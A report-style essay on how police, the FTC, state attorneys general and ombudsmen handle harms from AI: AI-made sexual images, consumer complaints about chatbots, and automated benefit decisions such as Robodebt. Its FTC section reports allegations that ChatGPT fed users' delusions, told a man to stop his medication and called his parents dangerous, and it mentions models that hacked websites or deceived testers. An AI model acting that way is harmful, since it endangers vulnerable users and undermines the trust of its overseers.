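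So the suspect's phone matters more than it did with ordinary photographs, and the victim's matters less. Refuge's support team describes some officers taking the woman's phone as evidence and leaving the suspect's alone. In other cases, police invited the suspect to a voluntary interview, which gave him time to delete everything. Some officers returned a phone with the images still on it and only advised its owner not to share them again. These are anecdotes, and Refuge has no count of such cases.

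### How the cases ended

Of the 21,905 offences in Refuge's data, 1,047 led to a charge or a summons to court. Police identified a suspect but brought no charge in 12,265 cases (56%).

| Outcome | Offences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or summons | 1,047 | 4.8% |
| Suspect identified, but the victim did not support further action | 6,848 | 31% |
| Suspect identified and victim supportive, but evidence fell short | 5,417 | 25% |
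| Everything else | 8,593 | 39% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, and presumably includes cases with no suspect, cases still open and other outcomes that Refuge did not ask about. All these figures cover intimate image abuse in general. If Wyss and colleagues are right, cases with AI-made images should more often end without a suspect, but nobody has the data to check.

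The most common known outcome is that the victim stopped supporting the case. Refuge suspects that blame, delay and poor protection led many victims to withdraw. This is plausible and matches what its support team hears, but the outcome code doesn't record a reason. Some victims may have only wanted the images removed, or may have feared the suspect. A force could easily find out by adding a short list of reasons to the closing form.

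The 25% figure is more awkward for police, because in those 5,417 cases officers had a suspect and a victim who wanted to continue, but couldn't gather enough evidence. Some of these cases could never have succeeded, since some suspects are innocent and some phones hold no evidence. But cases that failed because police seized a device too late would also be in this group.

Charge rates ranged from 0.9% in Dyfed-Powys to 10.4% in Cheshire. The Dyfed-Powys figure means little because the force recorded only 112 offences, and four more charges would have put it near the average. Larger forces make a better comparison. Greater Manchester, which borders Cheshire, brought charges in 105 of 2,917 cases, or 3.6%. At Cheshire's rate, it would have brought about 300. Both forces included threats in their figures, so counting threats doesn't explain the gap, but other differences in what they choose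 to record might. Refuge wants a national body to study what the better-performing forces do.

The charge rate fell from 5.8% in the year to June 2022 to 4.5% in the year to June 2025. Recorded offences rose from 4,058 to 5,151, while charges barely changed, from 236 to 233. Some of the later cases may still have been open when forces responded, so the final fall could be smaller. Refuge has no usable figures from London's Metropolitan Police and only limited ones from the West Midlands, so the national rate could be somewhat different.

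### Two reports that turned out to be true

At about 7 a.m. on 26 August 2025, a 13-year-old girl and two friends went to the guidance counsellor at their school in Thibodaux, Louisiana. They had heard that boys were passing round AI-made nude pictures of girls at the school. *13-year-old girl attacked a boy* (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025) reconstructs the day from a disciplinary hearing and police records.

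The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing. The boys had used Snapchat, an app that deletes messages seconds after someone views them. No pupil admitted anything. More girls came forward during the day, but the principal still doubted that the pictures existed. At the hearing, a lawyer asked why the deputy hadn't checked the accused boy's phone, and the principal replied, "Kids lie a lot."

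That afternoon the boy showed the pictures to a friend on the school bus. The girl hit him, others joined in, and she spent more than ten weeks out of the school. Investigators eventually found AI-made nudes of eight pupils and two adults. Three weeks after the fight, the sheriff's department charged one boy with ten counts under a new state law, and in December it charged a second. The school district says it followed its protocols and that the public has heard a one-sided story.

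The deputy already had a law to use. *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Curtis, 2026) reports that Louisiana politicians later introduced two bills in response to the case, but new offences wouldn't have changed much that morning, because the deputy lacked evidence and a way to get it. American police generally need consent or a warrant to search a phone, so the deputy couldn't simply have taken the boy's and looked. But several boys had told the girls about the pictures, and the deputy could have interviewed those boys separately. The principal treated the failure to find the pictures as a sign that the girls were lying, although an app that deletes its messages would leave nothing to find even if they were telling the truth.

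In 2021, women connected with Seoul National University began receiving pornographic images with their own faces on them through Telegram, an encrypted messaging service. When one of them went to the police in Seoul, the officer told her to write a complaint and said Telegram made investigation difficult. Six months later, police suspended the case because they couldn't identify a suspect, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seoul National University Version of 'N-bunbang' Exposed*. *Stop digital character assassination*, a newspaper editorial, says four police stations turned victims away.

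The women noticed that the faces in the images came from their profile pictures on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. They had since deleted some of those pictures, so whoever made the images had probably known them for a long time. They compared their saved contacts and found only one man they all had in common. Police dismissed the case against him for lack of leads, and two levels of prosecutors rejected the women's objections. The Seoul High Court then granted their request for a trial, as courts do for roughly 1% of such requests.

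Meanwhile, Won Eun-ji, a journalist and activist, had joined the chat room under a false identity. She spent nearly two years gaining the main perpetrator's trust and helped police arrest him. He received nine years in prison and an accomplice received three and a half, according to CNN (2025). Police found at least 61 victims.

Creating and distributing such images was already an offence in South Korea, and nothing suggests that the first officer thought the woman was lying. The officer lacked skill, or at least a method that didn't depend on Telegram. The women's method needed no technical knowledge. It also shows that the argument that anyone with an internet connection could be the culprit is only partly right, because a photo that only friends could see leaves far fewer suspects.

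Reports can also be false. In July 2026 sheriff's deputies in Livingston Parish, Louisiana, arrested a woman they had first treated as the victim of online threats and extortion, in a case involving AI-made nude photos. They said she was behind the scheme, according to WBRZ's *Woman arrested for AI nude photos, extortion* (2026). The arrest doesn't prove the allegation, but if the deputies are right, they exposed her by taking her report seriously. The account data and devices that would support a true report would also expose a false one, so an officer doesn't need to decide whether to believe a report when taking it.

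### What police are up against

Police often have trouble getting evidence from foreign platforms. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, says that Telegram's lack of cooperation limits police access to accounts and conversations. X asks for a subpoena, court order or similar document before it hands over user data, and its policy is to tell the user about the request, which could give a suspect time to wipe a phone before police arrive.

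Police access to Telegram data has improved a little. In January 2025, Seoul police said they had obtained crime-related data from Telegram for the first time. They announced 14 arrests in a case with more than 200 victims. Police no longer have a good reason to close a case on the first day just because it involves Telegram, although this doesn't prove that Telegram now answers most requests.

Arrest figures can understate how much police do, because in some countries, such as South Korea, police can book a suspect without arresting them. CNN reports 23 arrests from 964 deepfake cases in South Korea between January and October 2024. OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) reports 178 suspects booked and 297 cases in the first seven months of that year. Nearly three quarters of those suspects were aged 10 to 19, which may help explain why so few were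 arrested.

Examining digital evidence is also slow. Dorset Police told its requester that examining devices often takes a long time, so suspects might not yet have been charged. UN Women's *When justice fails* lists forensic backlogs among the main reasons cases stall worldwide. A new offence adds to these backlogs unless someone also pays for more examiners.

British police have begun to change how they take reports. The Revenge Porn Helpline is working with two national policing programmes to improve reporting and investigation. Police are also exploring image hashing, which turns a picture into a short code that software can match against other copies. The NPCC says this could let victims limit who sees the image and avoid having it shown in court. This would ease a common fear, though someone will probably still have to look at the picture once to confirm what it shows.

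Training is further behind. Refuge wants it to be mandatory for all officers and prosecutors. The government has promised better police training on violence against women and girls, but according to Jones the commitments don't explicitly mention abuse through technology. South Korea has gone further with its laws. In September 2024 it made possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes an offence and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing them from five years to seven, but neither change provides training for the officers who take reports.

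### The first hour

The steps below are for a desk officer or call handler who has just received a report of an AI-made sexual image. Nobody has tested them as a set. Each step addresses a failure described above and can be followed without knowing how the image was made.

1. **Check for danger.** Ask whether the person knows or suspects who did it, whether they live together, and whether there have been threats. Find out whether anyone in the image is under 18.
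2. **Take the account by asking questions.** Write it down for the person rather than sending them away to draft a complaint. Don't ask why they put photos online.
3. **Check the current law.** Keep a one-page list of offences at the desk, with the date of the last update. In England and Wales, making, requesting, sharing or threatening to share can each be enough. Never tell someone to come back after the image has spread.
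4. **Record the offence and the AI flag.** Do this even if there is no suspect and nobody can produce the image. If the system has no flag, put one agreed phrase in every log so that analysts can find the cases later.
5. **Save what may disappear.** Note usernames, links, times and the names of people who saw the image. With an adult's consent, keep screenshots of the messages and the account. Don't copy or forward a sexual image of a child, which can itself be an offence. Write down where it is and call a specialist.
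6. **Ask about the original photo.** Find out when the person posted it, who could see it and whether other victims have contacts in common with them.
7. **Protect the suspect's device and account data.** Ask an investigator the same day whether there are grounds to seize the phone, before anyone invites the suspect to an interview. Ask the platform to preserve the account's data while a formal request follows, and check first whether it will alert the user.
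8. **Agree what happens next.** Give the person a reference number, a named contact and a date for the next call. Put them in touch with a service that can help to get the image removed, because they shouldn't have to wait for the investigation. If the victim is a child, tell the school what it needs to do that day, including keeping the suspect off the victim's bus.

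## How consumer protection agencies sort complaints about AI

A chatbot's bad advice is rarely a crime, so people with complaints about it may do better with a consumer protection agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate a company without a criminal suspect. Many of the AI complaints to the FTC that have become public are about billing, usage limits or poor service. Some allege that a system's output harmed someone, and others are about scammers who used AI or only the name of an AI company.

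### A form made for scams

The FTC's online form offers ten categories plus "something else", according to BlackCloak's *When and How to Report Identity Theft and Fraud to the FTC*, a security company's help page. The person reporting picks a subcategory and says whether they sent any money. The Department of Justice's *Report Fraud to the FTC* (2026) uses a call about an expired car warranty as its example, and suggests noting phone numbers, job titles and badge numbers. The person describes what happened in a comments box.

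These questions work well for a complaint about a fake warranty, but they hardly apply to someone who has talked to a free chatbot for months. Almost everything that matters in their report ends up in the comments, which someone has to read before the information can be counted.

The reports go into Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's shared database. Only organisations with law enforcement power, such as the power to sue, arrest, fine or revoke licences, can apply to search it, according to the Consumer Sentinel Network's *Privacy Act Statement*. State attorneys general qualify, but hospitals and crisis lines don't. The public sees only aggregate figures, and journalists have had to file freedom of information requests to get the text of individual reports.

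The FTC has a practical reason not to resolve individual complaints, in addition to its duty to the public at large. Spending ten minutes on each of the 6.5 million reports from 2024 would take about 600 people working full time for a year.

### The ChatGPT complaints

A records request by the magazine WIRED produced 200 complaints about ChatGPT filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about billing or poor answers. At least seven, all filed between March and August 2025, alleged delusions, paranoia or similar crises.

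Two other news sites made their own requests. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on 93 complaints about ChatGPT from about one year. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* draws on about 200 complaints against several AI companies. The sets overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These complaints are allegations. The FTC removed the names before releasing the complaints, and neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could check whether the events happened or whether the chatbot caused them.

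Complaints about "poor answers" can involve physical harm. Gizmodo mentions a dog that fell ill after its owner followed ChatGPT's feeding advice, and a person who burned their skin following the chatbot's instructions for cleaning a washing machine.

The crisis reports are much more serious. On 13 March 2025, a woman in her fifties called the FTC from Utah. She said that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. She wanted help to stop it. According to the FTC's note of the call, which Gizmodo published, she had paid nothing for ChatGPT, her son was using her computer, and she hadn't contacted the company because she couldn't find a phone number.

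That note is organized like a fraud form. It records how the consumer came across the company, what she paid and what she did to resolve the matter, but not whether her son had actually stopped his medication, whether anyone was with him or whether a doctor knew. The call handler may have asked about these things and not written down the answers.

Other people complained about their own experiences. A person in Virginia in their early sixties described weeks in which ChatGPT allegedly told them a story of murder investigations and surveillance and confirmed that it was real. They wrote that they had been awake for more than 24 hours, afraid of being killed, and asked the FTC to pass the case to OpenAI's safety leadership and treat it as "a formal harm report". A complainant in Washington state counted 71 exchanges over 57 minutes in which ChatGPT first assured them they were not hallucinating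 and then took it back.

Some of these complaints are hard to take at face value. The Washington complaint ends by calling itself testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT helped to write it. A North Carolina complainant accused the company of stealing their "soulprint", then wrote that they felt very alone and asked for help. If a chatbot does feed someone's delusions, their report is likely to sound deluded, so staff who judge urgency by how credible a report sounds will tend to miss the people in most trouble.

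### Where the complaints ended up

Gizmodo's version doesn't show which category the Utah call went into, but FedScoop published a file in which many complaints still have their labels. More than twenty have labels ending in "Other-Other", some with "Tech Platform Misconduct" in front.

One of them came from a parent who had talked to ChatGPT after their son's funeral. According to the parent, the chatbot said it had made a joke about sexually assaulting a child. "This may not be the right place for this", the complaint begins. The same label appears on complaints about:

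- a missing image-upload feature
- a sexualised character that children could allegedly reach in the Grok app's "kid mode"
- an appeal to ban Chinese AI from the United States.

Counting the "Other-Other" complaints would not show an analyst what any of them was about. This is misclassification in the sense used here, even if nobody made a mistake, because "other" may have been the closest label available. One complaint has a tag that probably means machine-learning software assigned its category, and such software can only assign the categories it has been given.

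Without an AI flag, the practical way to find AI complaints is to search for company names, but this returns irrelevant complaints and misses relevant ones. The search for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, returned more than a dozen reports about fake cryptocurrency tokens with "XAI" in their names. It also returned a report from Colorado about a $200,000 investment made after a phone call from someone who "sounded exactly like Elon Musk". The voice may well have been cloned, which would make this harm by a person using AI, but the report turned up only because the swindler claimed a link with xAI. The search would have missed it if he had impersonated a grandson instead.

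Another weakness of raw counts is that they include near-duplicate complaints. At least five complaints in FedScoop's file use nearly the same text to protest against OpenAI's removal of an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, and one still contains the placeholder "(Country)". A reader might reasonably treat them as a single campaign about a product change. But merging them by their opening lines would have deleted one person's account of shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat solid food after losing the model, and of their psychiatrist changing their medication.

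Little is known about what happened next. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency doesn't respond to each complaint but uses complaints to decide where to investigate. She didn't say whether it was using these complaints to investigate any AI company. The released records don't show that anyone called the mother in Utah back.

### What set the FTC in motion

In September 2025, six months after her call, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots. The FTC says the power it used is meant for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. The companies had 45 days to answer.

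The reasons the commissioners put on record do not include complaints. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* refers to "media reports" about risks to children. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose conversations with ChatGPT became the subject of a lawsuit, and goes on to newspaper investigations. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) also cites two press articles, though Holyoak had been calling for a study since 22 April 2025, four days before the earlier article was published.

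The study's focus also suggests that the crisis complaints did not prompt it. It is mainly about children and teenagers, but every complainant whose age Gizmodo gives was 30 or older. A study prompted by those complaints would probably include more about adults who lose touch with reality.

Complaints could still have influenced the study. Gizmodo published its set in August 2025, about a month before the vote, so the commissioners may have seen them in the news. Staff may also have searched the database without saying so. But on the public record, lawsuits and the press prompted the study.

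The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required companies to provide monthly counts of complaints about chatbot outputs since January 2022, by topic and age group, along with the number each company had escalated, investigated or resolved. It also required the texts of complaints about harm, with identities removed. The FTC would struggle to produce the same figures from its own database, which gives the same label to a complaint about a death in the family and a complaint about a missing feature.

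The FTC's other AI work has mostly concerned what companies promise. It acted against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer" and against Workado for exaggerating how well its software detects AI-written text. Both examples come from Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece attacking a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026. Under that policy, a developer who steers a chatbot away from accuracy without telling users would probably be deceiving them. The article objects that the FTC didn't identify any deceived consumers.

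The FTC had relevant complaints on file that it could have mentioned. In July 2025 someone complained that OpenAI's safety filters "override factual accuracy" without proper disclosure, which is close to the FTC's own theory a year later. Another person reported paying for ChatGPT to help with legal work and receiving precedents that didn't exist. Neither complaint proves deception, but one might have expected an agency that says complaints guide its work to mention some.

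The FTC then opened a formal investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, connects the demands to incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so again the reported trigger was something other than consumer complaints. The demands also cover marketing and privacy, so the investigation might eventually include cases like the mother's.

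### The states, and one agency abroad

On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had been the first state to sue, in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Texas joined them on 23 October.

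The eight states' allegations are much closer to the crisis complaints than anything the FTC has published. The states say ChatGPT wins users' trust and then reinforces their delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps them plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and will keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI Saying ChatGPT Hurt Kids and Lied to Adults*).

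State attorneys general can search Consumer Sentinel and also take complaints directly, so they could have read the record of the Utah call. But news reports of the suits give no figures for complaints from residents and don't say that any complaint led to a case, so they don't show that the states listened to complainants and the FTC didn't. The states had just won an $18 billion settlement from Meta over children's safety, which may explain the timing of the suits as well as complaints would.

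States have a practical reason to keep individual reports. Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). Complaints from identifiable residents could help show who was misled and how.

One person in FedScoop's file had also complained to the Korea Consumer Agency after paying a total of $358.48 to a website that they said imitated ChatGPT. Korea's agency tries to settle disputes between individual consumers and firms, so it could at least pursue the refund, which the FTC could not. This single complaint, mentioned in passing, doesn't show how many complaints about AI the Korean agency receives or how they end. According to a notice on econsumer.gov, the cross-border complaints site, many agencies don't act for individuals, while others "have an obligation to investigate each complaint".

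| Body | Known complaints about AI | What it does for one person |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | 200 about ChatGPT, January 2023 to August 2025 | Gives advice but doesn't resolve the case |
| State attorneys general suing OpenAI | No figures in reports of the suits | Varies by state; the suits are on behalf of the public |
| Korea Consumer Agency | One, according to the complainant | Tries to settle disputes with firms |

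### Patterns or people

The FTC has good reason to act on patterns of complaints rather than individual ones. A single lawsuit can change a product that millions of people use, which replying to complainants cannot do. The Meta settlement, for example, included new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Complaints are also unverified, so an agency that acted on each one would sometimes punish companies for things that never happened. Answering everyone also attracts more complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards complaints to financial firms, has had to cope with a surge.

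But the argument holds only if somebody can see the pattern. That is often true of scams, because a thousand victims name the same fake company and report the same kind of loss. Seven crisis reports among 200 are 3.5% of complaints about one product, and a tiny fraction of everything the FTC receives. If they are filed under "other", collecting more complaints won't make them easier to see.

Acting on patterns is also slow. Nineteen months passed between the mother's call and the eight states' suits. That may be reasonably fast for litigation, but it is too slow to help a man who may have stopped taking his medication that week.

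The FTC can respond to urgent reports without knowing whether ChatGPT caused a breakdown or was merely involved in one. The strongest objection to responding is that the FTC isn't a health service, and its staff can't diagnose anyone or establish the cause. But the son needed help either way, and referring his mother to someone qualified doesn't commit the FTC to any view of OpenAI. The agency can keep using patterns in complaints to decide whom to sue and use a different test to decide whom to call back.

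Reports of immediate danger would probably be few enough to manage. If one in a thousand of the FTC's reports described such danger, the agency would receive about 18 a day. The true share is unknown, and searching for words like "suicide" would produce false alarms, but even several times that number would need only a small team.

A workable rule would be that if a report suggests someone could come to serious harm within days, the agency connects the reporter to help before finishing the complaint and sends the report to the company's safety staff the same day. The rule would apply regardless of how much money was lost, what proof exists or what caused the harm.

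Under that rule, the handler who took the Utah call would have stopped at the word "medication" and asked the caller whether her son was still taking it, whether he had talked about hurting himself or anyone else, and whether he was alone. If there was an immediate threat, the next call would have been to 911. Otherwise the handler would have stayed on the line while transferring her to 988, the national crisis line, which also advises worried relatives. Utah has mobile crisis teams that can visit people at home.

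She owned the computer and could have blocked ChatGPT on it, but she would also have needed advice on whether to do so. The chatbot was allegedly telling her son that his parents were dangerous, and blocking it might have seemed to confirm this. A crisis worker is better placed to judge whether to block it than an FTC call handler or a frightened parent.

The second half of the rule deals with the phone number the mother couldn't find. The FTC would need an agreed safety contact at each large chatbot company. With her permission, the handler would send OpenAI the account's email address and a short description of the danger, and OpenAI could look at the account without telling her what was in it. The FTC probably couldn't force the company to act on the report, but it could record whether anyone replied and call the mother two days later to ask whether help had come. The call matters because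 referrals can fail too. FedScoop's file includes a complaint from someone who said 988 had harmed them emotionally.

The rule is harder to apply to web reports because the person isn't on the phone. Staff would have to read the flagged reports every day and call or write to those who left contact details. The complainant in Virginia had already been awake for more than 24 hours, so even a reply the next morning might have come late. Staff can't follow up with people who report anonymously, so the form itself would have to show them a crisis number before they press "submit".

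## How ombudsmen find a faulty system behind single complaints

Unlike the FTC, an ombudsman looks into individual cases and can ask an office or firm for its file. This should make ombudsmen good at catching harm caused by a system's own decision. But they take complaints one at a time, and a faulty system can produce hundreds that look unrelated.

### From complaint to recommendation

A caseworker first checks that the ombudsman covers the organization, that the organization's decision affected the person complaining, and that the complaint was made in time. The organization must also have had a chance to respond. British financial firms normally get eight weeks. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers national government agencies, can turn people away until they have complained to the agency.

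The rule makes sense, because an office can correct its own typing error faster than anyone else can. But it also means that the ombudsman sees only complaints the office hasn't resolved. Suppose a faulty program stops payments to 100 people and 20 of them complain. If the office pays 18 of them what they are owed, two reach the ombudsman, and nobody is looking into the losses of the 80 who didn't complain.

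If the complaint goes ahead, the caseworker collects documents and both sides' accounts. Many cases end without a formal finding. The New South Wales Ombudsman in Australia, for example, settles complaints through inquiries or conciliation where it can. If a case isn't settled, the ombudsman decides it. Many ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, but a decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

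Many ombudsmen can also investigate a whole system on their own initiative. This power matters most for automated decisions, because a single case file may show that a result is wrong without showing that the program made the same error in other cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service works only from complaints, but it shares what it notices with the regulator.

### Why the complaint looks personal

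The woman whose benefits stopped doesn't know that software was involved. She will tell the ombudsman that she declared everything, that she waited two hours on the phone and that her rent is due. A caseworker would naturally record this as a dispute about evidence or a complaint about poor service, and close it once the benefits office restored her payments.

Like the person complaining, the organisation may not know that software alone made the decision. The UK's data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers about hiring software between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean*, the regulator found that many were probably leaving decisions to software alone without realising it. A caseworker who asks whether a decision was automated could therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

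### "Very few complaints" about AI

In February, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that it was receiving "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI. It also cited a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England in which around three quarters of firms were using AI. Harris (2026) wrote a month later in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that the number of complaints was still low.

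Firms' AI may do little harm. "Deploying AI" can mean summarising documents for staff, and the survey figure doesn't show how many decisions about customers involve it. Or AI may be causing harm, but customers don't recognise its role and complain about a refused loan or a frozen account without mentioning software. Firms may also settle these complaints before they reach the ombudsman. Some may never get as far as a settlement, since firms increasingly use AI to sort complaints, and the service warns that rigid systems could filter out complex cases.

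The service could take 400 of its closed complaints about refused loans, frozen accounts and rejected claims, and ask each firm whether software had scored, ranked or flagged the customer. If software had done so in 100 cases and only three of those customers had mentioned it, complaints that mention software would be rare mostly because customers don't realize it was used. The service could then compare how often it sided with the customer in those 100 cases and in the other 300. If the two groups involved similar decisions, similar rates would suggest that the software was no worse than the staff, at least for people who complain.

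To test whether firms settle the complaints earlier, someone would have to run the same check on the firms' own complaint records. To find people who never complained, the FCA would need to sample decisions rather than complaints.

Nobody has published such a comparison, so the low number is weak evidence for any of these explanations. The service's requests to the FCA slightly support the second. It wants firms to tell both the ombudsman and the customer how AI contributed to an outcome, and it probably wouldn't ask for this if firms already did it.

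There is also a group that the service can't help. If someone loses their savings by following financial advice from an AI platform, the complaint falls outside its remit. Citizens Advice has told it that people are already running into trouble this way. Counting the people it turns away for this reason would cost the service little and would show how large the gap is. (Many customers now use AI to write their complaints, but that is a problem of workload and not evidence of harm.)

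### Robodebt: what the complaints showed

Robodebt is the nickname of an Australian scheme that demanded money back from people who had received benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later examined the officials' emails, so it is unusually clear what the Ombudsman asked and what the departments held back.

The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If someone didn't supply fortnightly figures, the system spread the tax figure evenly over the period of employment. Suppose a woman earned $13,000 from July to December, then lost her job and lived on benefits until June, truthfully declaring no income in those months. If the tax data wrongly showed her employed all year, the system would divide $13,000 by 26 and record her as earning $500 a fortnight. It would then count $6,500 as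 undeclared income from her time on benefits and calculate that she had to repay some of those benefits.

The department had been averaging income in some cases for years, but on a smaller scale. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that staff had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, and that the department expected to handle about 783,000 in 2016–17. The department also stopped asking employers for pay records, so people had to find their own payslips, sometimes from six years earlier and from firms that had closed.

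Full automation began in September 2016, and complaints soon rose. The Ombudsman's office received 1,563 approaches about Centrelink, the department's benefits service, in January 2017, compared with 835 the previous July. Using a separate code, it counted 241 complaints about the new debts between November and January, a count that leaves out September and October. A senior member of the office later told the Royal Commission that rises in complaints are "always a red flag", according to The New Daily's *Department withheld robodebt advice* (2023). The office opened an investigation on 10 January 2017, only about four months after full automation began.

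The complaints were about confusing letters, missing phone numbers and unhelpful staff. Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, describes a woman he calls Ms H, who received a demand for $5,874.53 because the system had spread her wages over a whole year, even though she had left the job in November 2010. Staff told her she could do nothing without payslips, but the department had confirmed her leaving date with the employer at the time and still had the record. The department eventually cut her debt to zero.

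Six of the people in Glenn's case studies received demands totaling $20,597. After staff reassessed their cases, they owed $1,717, or 8% of that. Glenn chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often debts were wrong. But in case after case, the amount fell sharply once a person checked actual earnings, and in several the original figure came from averaging. Someone handling just one of these complaints would have seen confusion over payslips.

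The department's own complaint figures looked much better. It told the Ombudsman that complaints amounted to less than 1% of the letters it had sent. Glenn suggests the figure was low partly because the department didn't count people who asked for a reassessment, even if it removed their debt. One woman emailed a minister to say she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. Apparently the department didn't record that as a complaint either. Financial firms could unintentionally hide harm from AI in the same way if they correct decisions on request and count only formal complaints.

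### What the Ombudsman asked, and what he was told

The Ombudsman's staff asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts would be too high, and it hadn't. Glenn concluded that the department therefore couldn't tell how many debts were wrong or by how much, and suggested testing a sizeable sample, including people who had never replied.

He was nevertheless satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. That was a weak test, because the information was often incomplete and the system filled the gaps with an average. He was also reassured that about 20% of people contacted turned out to owe nothing, much as under the manual process. But 20% of 20,000 cases is 4,000, and 20% of 783,000 is about 157,000, so the department would be asking nearly forty times as many people who owed nothing to explain themselves.

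The more important question was whether averaging was legal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and testimony. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that the law didn't support averaging. In January 2017, during the Ombudsman's investigation, an official there asked for new advice on whether it was lawful as a "last resort". The lawyer answered yes, in general terms and without details of the data.

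On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. The department's own lawyers thought the request covered both pieces of advice, but the department sent only the new one.

The Ombudsman's staff noticed that papers from the other department included a 2015 briefing for ministers that mentioned a need to change the law, and on 24 February they asked for the advice behind it. This time officials supplied the 2014 advice and said the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Royal Commission found that explanation false. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but it didn't refer her to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

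Staff at Human Services saw the Ombudsman's outline as a chance to "effectively co-write the report". Inviting an agency to comment on a draft is normal and catches mistakes. But the Ombudsman's office was short of time, and one official expected it to copy and paste the department's wording.

### Why the scheme went on

The Ombudsman had the power to demand documents through formal notices, with penalties for ignoring them, but his office asked for them instead and relied on officials to cooperate, according to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*. The office also had no clear right to search the departments' computer systems for what they had left out.

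Glenn had doubts of his own, so deception doesn't explain everything. A draft of his report discussed whether averaging was legal, but he removed that text. He told the Royal Commission that his team was concerned but couldn't reach a firm contrary view. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports the Commission's reply that he could have sought outside legal advice, recommended that the department get some, or simply left the doubts in. An ombudsman who can't tell whether a system is lawful can say so and ask the agency to prove it.

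The published report made eight recommendations, mostly about clearer letters, better help and fairer treatment. A minister used it to defend the scheme, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022). The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the recommendations while the system was still sending debts. The government stopped relying on averages only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method broke the law, and a court ruled against it that year. By then the government had wrongly taken more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission concluded that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good".

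That seems harsh on an office that had spotted the problem quickly and won some real improvements, but it is probably right that fixing the letters made an unlawful scheme easier to use. The Royal Commission recommended giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman and giving the Ombudsman direct access to agencies' computer systems. The anti-corruption commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

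### Old rules and newer models

Robodebt matched records and divided income by the number of fortnights. It was not modern AI, and a person with payslips and a calculator could show that its answer was wrong. But people who complain about an AI decision are in a similar position. They get a letter with a result, don't know how the system reached it and have to disprove it. Correcting individual cases can also hide a fault they share, as it did with Robodebt.

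Checking is harder when the system is a model that has learned from past cases, because it may contain no rule that a caseworker can read and compare with the law. The ombudsman may need the agency to run test cases through the model, for instance by changing one detail about a person to see whether the score changes.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters for years and demanded back entire benefits over small errors. Much of the harm came from harsh rules and the officials who applied them. But the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications staff should check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

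The Dutch National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the tax authority had treated 232 families too harshly, and recommended compensation. That was a better result than the Australian one, though most parents waited years longer for redress. The data protection authority later revealed that the model used nationality. Parents could complain about losing their benefits, but they couldn't know why they had been selected for a check.

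### When there is no surge

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has since investigated another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose benefits for missing appointments or job applications. A 2022 law required a person to consider each jobseeker's circumstances before payments were cancelled, but the system kept cancelling them automatically. It cancelled payments to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*.

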